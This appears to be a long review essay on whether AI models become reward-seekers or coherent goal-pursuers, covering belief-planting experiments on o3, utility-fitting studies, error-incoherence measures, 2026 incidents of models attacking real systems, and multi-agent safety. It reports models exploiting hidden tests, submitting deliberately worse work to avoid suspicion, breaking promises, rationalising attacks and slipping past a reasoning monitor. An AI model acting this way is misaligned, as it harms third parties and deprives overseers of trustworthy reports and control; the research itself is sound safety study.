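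A model could also please graders as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining or gaining influence later. Such a model would stop pleasing graders once they lost their power over it. To show that a model values reward for its own sake, researchers would need to see it reliably pass Turner's test, choosing reward over completing the task, even when the reward brings it nothing further. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

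### What models write about their graders

There is plenty of evidence of reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects recent cases. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

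The second case also involves reasoning about a checker, and other models do this openly. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, an early and a late version wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

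This kind of writing is an unreliable guide to motive, partly because a model can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

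Asking a model directly whom it serves doesn't help much either. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

### Planting opposite beliefs

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before testing it. They trained it further on synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that presented a false claim as true. One claim was that OpenAI's graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The documents described what graders or people preferred but never how a model had responded, so the model had no response to copy.

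Planting a single belief was not enough. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that follows a grader's taste may be assuming that users share it.

They therefore planted two conflicting beliefs at once and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

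$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of outputs that have feature $f$ (here, comprehensions), $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the rival authority. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is that share for the copy that thinks the grader wants the feature and the rival doesn't. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the rival. A general liking for comprehensions raises both terms and largely cancels out.

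The rival authorities were users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which the researchers expected to have the least influence. Besides the choice between comprehensions and loops, they used two other coding-style choices with no right answer: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. Each copy of the model was trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority, matched in length and similar in structure and tone.

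The researchers applied the method to four stages of one o3 reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used 36 copies for each stage, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

### How far o3 followed the grader

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever other authority it was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any preference it had read about. The gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

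Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The share of attempts in which the model broke its promise was:

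| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare odds because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. Switching the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. In one late transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model noted that the leadership objected to broken promises, reasoned that the grader would be running unit tests, and wrote "This is explicit deception" before going ahead.

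Before it read any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate, so being told that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour much more. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty brought it to mind. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but the gap is easier to interpret because it compares two copies that both read about honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small at the early stage and large at the late stage.

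### Checks on the method

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method always points to the grader, which would make the o3 results meaningless. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least thoroughly. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at establishing whom it favours overall.

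They also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat had also made the models more responsive to a grader's tastes on an unrelated matter. Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, but training a model to do the first can evidently increase the second.

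The late o3 versions might also have absorbed the documents better, or had more chances to remember them because they reasoned for longer. The researchers examined these and other explanations and found that none accounted for the increase. Still, they observed the increase in a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The null result may mean that Olmo's training produced no reward-seeking, or that the planted beliefs did not take hold. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work.

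Model families also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to the next. When they trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised cheating much more readily.

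Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, now describes models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. As an example of the danger, Meinke cites models breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded this, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. But a general habit of finishing tasks by any available means could also have led to the break-in, and only a test that separates the task from the score could distinguish these explanations. The o3 results are good evidence that a long run of reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but given one failed replication and such differences between model families, they don't yet show that this usually happens.

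### Turner's reply

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Some readers take the spread of reward hacking as proof that he was wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A system may try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it, or it may find an unintended solution that scores well, such as copying the expected answers into its code. His essay was about the first kind, and nearly all observed reward hacking is of the second.

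As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards editing its own reward function. The model edited the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also warns against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. When a model writes about getting a higher reward, it may only mean doing well, it may be imitating how people write about AI, or it may be seeking the reward for some further purpose.

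In 2022 he thought a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal, but he now accepts that language models learn the concept before reinforcement learning begins. He therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. Disproving this prediction would require a model that chooses reward over the finished task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

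The contrastive design answers his worry about written reasoning because it measures what the model does, not what it writes. If "reward" were only a loose word for doing well, it should matter much less whether the documents assigned a preference to the grader or to the leadership. The late o3 version comes close to passing Turner's test. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it usually kept its promise and left the task undone.

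But honesty may have pushed the model towards the same behaviour, and the model had no opportunity to interfere with its score. The study's definition of reward-seeking also deliberately includes models that please graders as a means to some other end. The results therefore do not refute Turner's narrower claim. They do count against assuming that every kind of reward-seeking is rare, which matters more for many safety purposes. A supervisor cannot rely on a model's promise if the model keeps it only when it expects a grader to care, whatever its ultimate reason for wanting approval.

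To test the narrower claim, researchers could convince a model that a grader's verdict will have no effect on its training, its deployment or anything else, and see whether it still seeks approval. Convincing the model would be difficult if it treats every unusual situation as a possible test.

### How instructions change what a reward teaches

If training strengthens whatever thinking led to a reward, then the same reward for the same action can teach different things, depending on why the model acted. Studies of reward hacking support this. Højmark and colleagues summarise *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) and related work as finding that models rewarded for openly cheating on tests also behaved worse on prompts unlike those in their training. A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment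 from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), found some of the effect outside a company's own training system.

How a model behaves after training depends a great deal on how the training instructions were worded. In a method called inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid's group and others have used, the instructions during training tell the model to cheat. The model then misbehaves less once those instructions are removed, although some unwanted behaviour can remain. Højmark and colleagues explain this by the gap between what the developers asked for and what they rewarded. A model rewarded for faking test results gets practice in ignoring the developers if they asked for working code, but it is following their instructions if they asked it to pass the tests by any means.

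This strongly supports Turner's general view. The reward function is the same in both cases and the model may write the same code, yet training gives it different tendencies. Anyone predicting its goals from the reward function alone would miss the difference.

Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. Scores rose on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training areas, and the gains persisted when testers pushed against them. This is encouraging, but a skilled reward-seeker would also do well on those benchmarks if it recognised what they measured. Planting opposite beliefs about the grader could help show whether training had produced a reward-seeker.

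### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives a simple account of how motives spread. When an action earns a high reward, the model gets better at that action and becomes more likely to act on the motive behind it, at the expense of its other motives. Both changes carry over to other tasks, and more strongly to more similar ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) is an attempt to make such accounts precise. Written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, it introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The purpose is to let developers find and remove the cause of a bad trait. One prediction is that if total computing power stays fixed, more varied training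 favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation, which is not the framework's own, shows why. Suppose a training run consists of $T = 10{,}000$ attempts spread evenly over $N$ environments. With probability $p$, the model tries to work out what the grader will check. Otherwise it uses a trick that works only in the current environment. Practice at reading graders helps everywhere, so over the whole run the two approaches get

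$$\text{reading the grader: } pT \qquad\qquad \text{each local trick: } \frac{(1-p)\,T}{N}$$

attempts' worth of practice. If $p$ is 5 per cent, reading the grader gets 500, however many environments there are. Each local trick gets 950 if there are 10 environments, but fewer than 10 if there are 1,000. If both are equally hard to learn, reading the grader gets more practice whenever

$$N > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

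which means more than 19 environments if $p$ is 5 per cent, and more than 199 if it is 0.5 per cent. Once the better-practised strategy earns more than the alternatives, training makes it more common, in the same way that it selected Alice over Bob in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, produced a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking was before training, the more variety it needed to dominate, but over the range studied, it always dominated given enough variety. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The formula above also gives nearly a straight line when $p$ is small.

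The calculation compares reading the grader with narrow tricks and no other strategies. Careful reasoning and an honest effort to do what the user asked are also useful in every environment, so training on varied environments should favour them too. If Christiano's reply to Turner is right, reward-seeking beats honest effort only where graders are flawed. The danger then comes from combining varied environments with flawed graders, and adding environments with accurate graders might do little harm.

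Apollo Research has tested its framework on several training pipelines and models. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction about variety but can't confirm it, because the later versions also differed from the earlier ones in how much training they had received. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same total computing power for each, and measure each copy's gap in favour of the grader. The gap should grow with the number of environments. Repeating the experiment with the graders' known flaws repaired would show whether variety alone can widen the gap. If the gap grew just as much with accurate graders, developers could not prevent reward-seeking just by writing better tests.

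## Whether a model's choices fit one stable goal

A model that reliably sides with its grader has at least one stable preference. Researchers have also studied whether language models rank all outcomes, as a utility function requires, and whether that ranking guides their behaviour. The results depend heavily on how the researchers ask.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, presented the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

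They then gave every outcome $o$ a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well these numbers predicted choices they had left out of the fit.

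Across 23 models, the predictions became more accurate and circular preferences became rarer as the models became more capable. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. They also valued gambles at close to the average utility of the possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

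The fitted utility function is better evidence than one that merely restates behaviour, because it describes all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes with 1,000 numbers and also predicts new answers.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices appeared to place about as much value on one Japanese life as on ten American ones, and more on its own wellbeing than on that of a middle-class American. Larger models had stronger preferences against having their values changed, although they also tended to choose against gaining power by coercion.

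The figure of ten lives needs careful reading. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country. If two countries have the same $a$, the numbers of lives with equal utility are in the ratio

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

A ratio of ten requires a gap of 2.3 between the two values of $b$ when $a = 1$, but only 0.23 when $a = 0.1$. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved.

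### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed much the same when they translated the questions, reworded them, added typos or changed the labels on the options. But they still forced the models to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed the midpoint, GPT-4o again valued the countries unequally.

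Forcing the choice may have created the ranking, or the neutral option may have let the model give the answer it had learned was acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need to see what the model does when it has to allocate something, such as places on a rescue boat.

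Khan and colleagues also gave five models opinion surveys and changed only the layout. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. On average it picks each option 50 per cent of the time, so it looks indifferent, but the order fully determines each choice. The fitted utilities may therefore describe the model's average choices well but predict a single decision poorly.

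In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices matter slightly more by requiring 20 models to start work on whichever task they picked. When the models chose between questions from the website Quora, more capable models again had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). The trend weakened somewhat but remained when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured options in one position. For a set of professional tasks, leaving out those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

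Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting choices, but it leaves open whether the more capable models have better-organised values or have just stopped favouring the first option.

The preferences were often ones no developer would have wanted. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Developers usually reward models for doing tedious work, so this aversion supports Turner's view that a system's preferences need not match its reward. However, Wang and colleagues could not tell where the preferences came from, because they had no access to the models before their later training.

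### Better versions of the same outcome

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to retest the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues had reported. They took 100 outcomes from the original study and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. As the outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often.

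Across 16 model configurations, this held in 59.5 per cent of cases. It did not hold more often for larger models, and in the GPT-5.4 family the middle-sized model scored higher than the full-sized one. Scores rose when the models reasoned before answering, from 41 to 59 per cent for the full-sized model. Even with reasoning, the average score was 89 per cent for outcomes about life and species but only 39 per cent for those about personal freedom.

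The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92 per cent chance of keeping the right order, only 61 per cent of the sequences would pass. However, the test is also lenient, since a model that ignores the improvements entirely passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 per cent, but its choices changed very little from the worst version to the best.

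A rising curve fitted most of the sequences closely. The models therefore have something like a ranking, with many small contradictions. Those contradictions may not matter for learning whether a model prefers peace to war. They matter more if an AI has to choose among thousands of similar plans, because a thorough search is likely to find places where the ranking is wrong.

### Whether the ranking guides behaviour

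People can rank outcomes without working harder for the ones they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven AI models. They first repeated the fitting procedure, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

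Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an explicit appeal for more effort won 77 per cent, so the models could have done better.

This is good evidence that the fitted utilities do not work as incentives, at least for the quality of writing, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless. A conscientious translator can have favourite charities and still translate just as carefully for the others, and developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits. The models did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful, winning 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. The consequences of their work can therefore affect its quality, but a ranking like Mazeika's did not predict how.

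A ranking might predict decisions better if researchers inferred it from decisions of the same kind. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a diagnosis. From these they worked out how bad the model must consider a missed illness compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$. If the model can't defer the decision, it should diagnose illness when the probability is above

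$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

A model that rates a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness at any probability above 10 per cent. If it does so only above 25 per cent, its decisions imply that a miss is just three times as bad.

Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices were substantially but not perfectly consistent. All the models they tested had trouble describing the trade-off their own decisions implied, and trouble adopting a different one when a user specified it. So a model can act on a fairly regular objective but describe it wrongly, which makes asking a model about its goals a less reliable way to learn them.

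### Consistent errors and random errors

Instead of asking what models prefer, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how they fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. One that is merely confused should fail in different ways. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

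$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 10. An old model answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half, and a new model answers 10 or 12:

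| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| New model | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The new model is no more erratic than the old one. Its error-incoherence is five times as high only because its consistent error has shrunk. Capable models can therefore be "more incoherent" by this measure because they have improved.

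The experiments covered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs scored by unit tests, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but noticeably more incoherent. Yet when the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for most models. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause.

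Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed the same or fell with size, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

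Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. Averaging nine answers from the new model in the table cuts the variance to one ninth of its original value and the error-incoherence to 10 per cent. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because actions such as deleting a company's records can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that nobody should expect a language model to act as an optimiser unless developers put considerable effort into making it one. Developers are now making that effort by training models to complete long tasks and rewarding the results.

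The study also provides little evidence about badly chosen objectives. Its tasks had clear correct answers, and the researchers did not think the training objectives were meaningfully wrong for those tasks. They write that where an objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. The finding therefore counts against the idea that capable models will develop consistent wrong goals by themselves, but it does not address Russell's King Midas problem.

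There is a further difficulty with using this measure to judge danger. Suppose a model ought never to attack a real company, and score each run as 1 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. If it attacks in a share $p$ of runs, then

$$\text{Bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{Error} = p, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = 1 - p$$

A model that attacks in one run out of 20 has an error-incoherence of 95 per cent. In that one run, it might still plan carefully for hours and overcome every obstacle. The harm depends on how well the model pursues an aim within a single run, but error-incoherence only measures how consistent the model is across runs.

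### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models under test pursued an aim for hours against real targets. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The exercises asked each model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

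In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have taken those statements at face value. It identified two faults, recklessness, which is a willingness to do harm to finish the task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

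The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

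Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it continued the attack, so the first result doesn't show a firm commitment to avoiding harm.

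Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. It also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. By the formula above, error-incoherence would be 20 per cent for Mythos 5 and 70 per cent for the newer models, even though they did harm much less often. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

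In a separate incident in July, agents in a routine test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. This time the testers had given the models internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. The Record reported that AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident but also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

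In the most serious case, according to The Record, Mythos 5 decided on its own to attack a real target. AISI examined why in a later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The testers had not forbidden the models to manipulate people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the need for such instructions had not been clear for models with alignment training. That training evidently did not restrain the models as the testers expected.

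### Two readings of the incidents

For people who see advanced AI as an optimiser, these incidents are close to what the theory predicts. The models had a modest goal, finding a piece of hidden information, and unauthorised access helped them achieve it. They pursued that goal for many hours and worked around obstacles. Instrumental convergence requires only that harmful means be useful for the goal, so it can apply even when the goal lasts a single afternoon.

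People who doubt that models have stable goals can point to the same transcripts. Small changes to the evidence or wording changed what some of the models did. One run stopped at a point where most replays continued. Copies of Mythos 5 recognised something the original had denied. Anthropic also mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. The testers had also set tasks that the models could not complete as intended, and in Anthropic's four cases they had not said which systems were off limits.

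The biased reasoning is especially hard for the optimiser theory to explain. The formula for expected utility separates an agent's beliefs, $p(o \mid a)$, from its values, $u(o)$, so wanting to continue gives the agent no reason to believe that its surroundings are simulated. An agent that cared only about the task would not need that belief, since it would attack real and simulated systems alike. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, its repeated return to the idea suggests that it gave some weight to avoiding harm and reasoned its way around that concern.

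That is closer to the many competing values described in shard theory and in Heylighen's work. However, it is not very reassuring, because the values that opposed the attack were outweighed. Heylighen expected models not to consider harmful steps that seemed remote from anything in their training, but an attack is the obvious step in a hacking exercise.

Mythos 5 may not have really believed that it was in a simulation. It admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness, accepted the simulation claim and would have missed the incident. If the model had learned to write what a reader would accept, its words are poor evidence of its beliefs, and it is again plausible that the model was an optimiser pursuing the task.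 Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that its words and beliefs differed.

A more direct test would vary the value of finishing the task and the harm involved, and measure how the model trades them off, as Yamin and colleagues did for diagnoses. If one trade-off predicted the model's behaviour in hacking exercises, business decisions and medical advice, a stable utility function would describe the model well. If the trade-off differed in each setting, analysts would have to study the model's goals task by task.

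Even then, developers could not rely on the goals being short-lived. They are giving models longer tasks, and a model with no lasting goal of its own may still pursue a goal for a year if someone asks it to maximise a company's annual profit.

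## Whether the system to analyse is one agent or many

A company that wants AI to maximise its annual profit could use one model to set prices and another to order stock. Staff might approve the larger purchases, and rival firms' models might react to all of these decisions. The people and models involved may not all share an objective.

Suppose one shop's program always charges 99 per cent of a rival's price for a book, and the rival's program charges 110 per cent of the first shop's price. Each round multiplies both prices by 1.089, so after 30 rounds a 20-euro book costs about 260 euros. Neither program aims at that price. An analyst who fitted one utility function to the pair would conclude that the system values expensive books and look for a bad goal, when the fault lies in how two harmless rules interact. Several researchers expect much of the risk from advanced AI to come from interactions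 of this kind.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) set out an early version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calling it Comprehensive AI Services. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. A superb translation system might require knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it turns one text into another and then stops. Developing new AI services is also one of these tasks, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

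Drexler accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem but thinks it implies very little here. A system that acts only once can't make inconsistent choices, however much it knows. Combining many such systems needn't produce a utility maximiser either, because there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

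He also sees competition between services as a safety tool. Some services would propose plans, and others, with different histories and information, would look for faults in them. A single honest critic could expose a deceptive answer, so deception would succeed only if every critic cooperated. He wants researchers to study how to define bounded tasks, how to predict what people would approve of, and when evolutionary pressure might lead a collection of services to behave strategically.

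Drexler expected general-purpose agents to offer little that services could not. Developers have built such agents anyway, and the models in Anthropic's hacking incidents chose their own steps for up to 34 hours. He conceded that services could combine into a single agent, by design or by accident. His argument about critics is still good if the critics differ from the systems they check, but copies of one model in both roles may share blind spots.

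### Patchworks and institutions

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents none of which is generally intelligent. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by having one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third write code to analyse the trends. Businesses have a reason to build such networks because cheap specialised models are good enough for most tasks. People might not notice when a network became generally capable, since testing any one agent would not reveal it.

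Tomašev and colleagues want more safety researchers to design markets for agents. They propose four layers of protection, which are market rules, minimum standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. An agent might have to deposit money before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee for making everyone else's searches worse. Monitors would look for clusters of agents that had started working as a stable unit.

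They also warn that agents will learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so they recommend measures that change and stay hidden. Staying just below the threshold is reward hacking, with the market's rules in place of the reward function. Splitting AI into many agents does not remove the problem of specifying a good objective, because the people who set the fees and penalties face it too.

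*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) claims more broadly that intelligence has always been social. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense cleverer than the scribe. This resembles Weinbaum and Veitas's idea of open-ended intelligence, in which a sufficiently varied population can produce a higher level of cognition.

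Evans and his co-authors also find a "society of thought" inside single models. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, work through hard problems by writing something like a debate between different perspectives, and that amplifying the debate improves accuracy. This is evidence about how models reason, but it doesn't show that the perspectives have different goals, since one network trained on one score writes all the parts.

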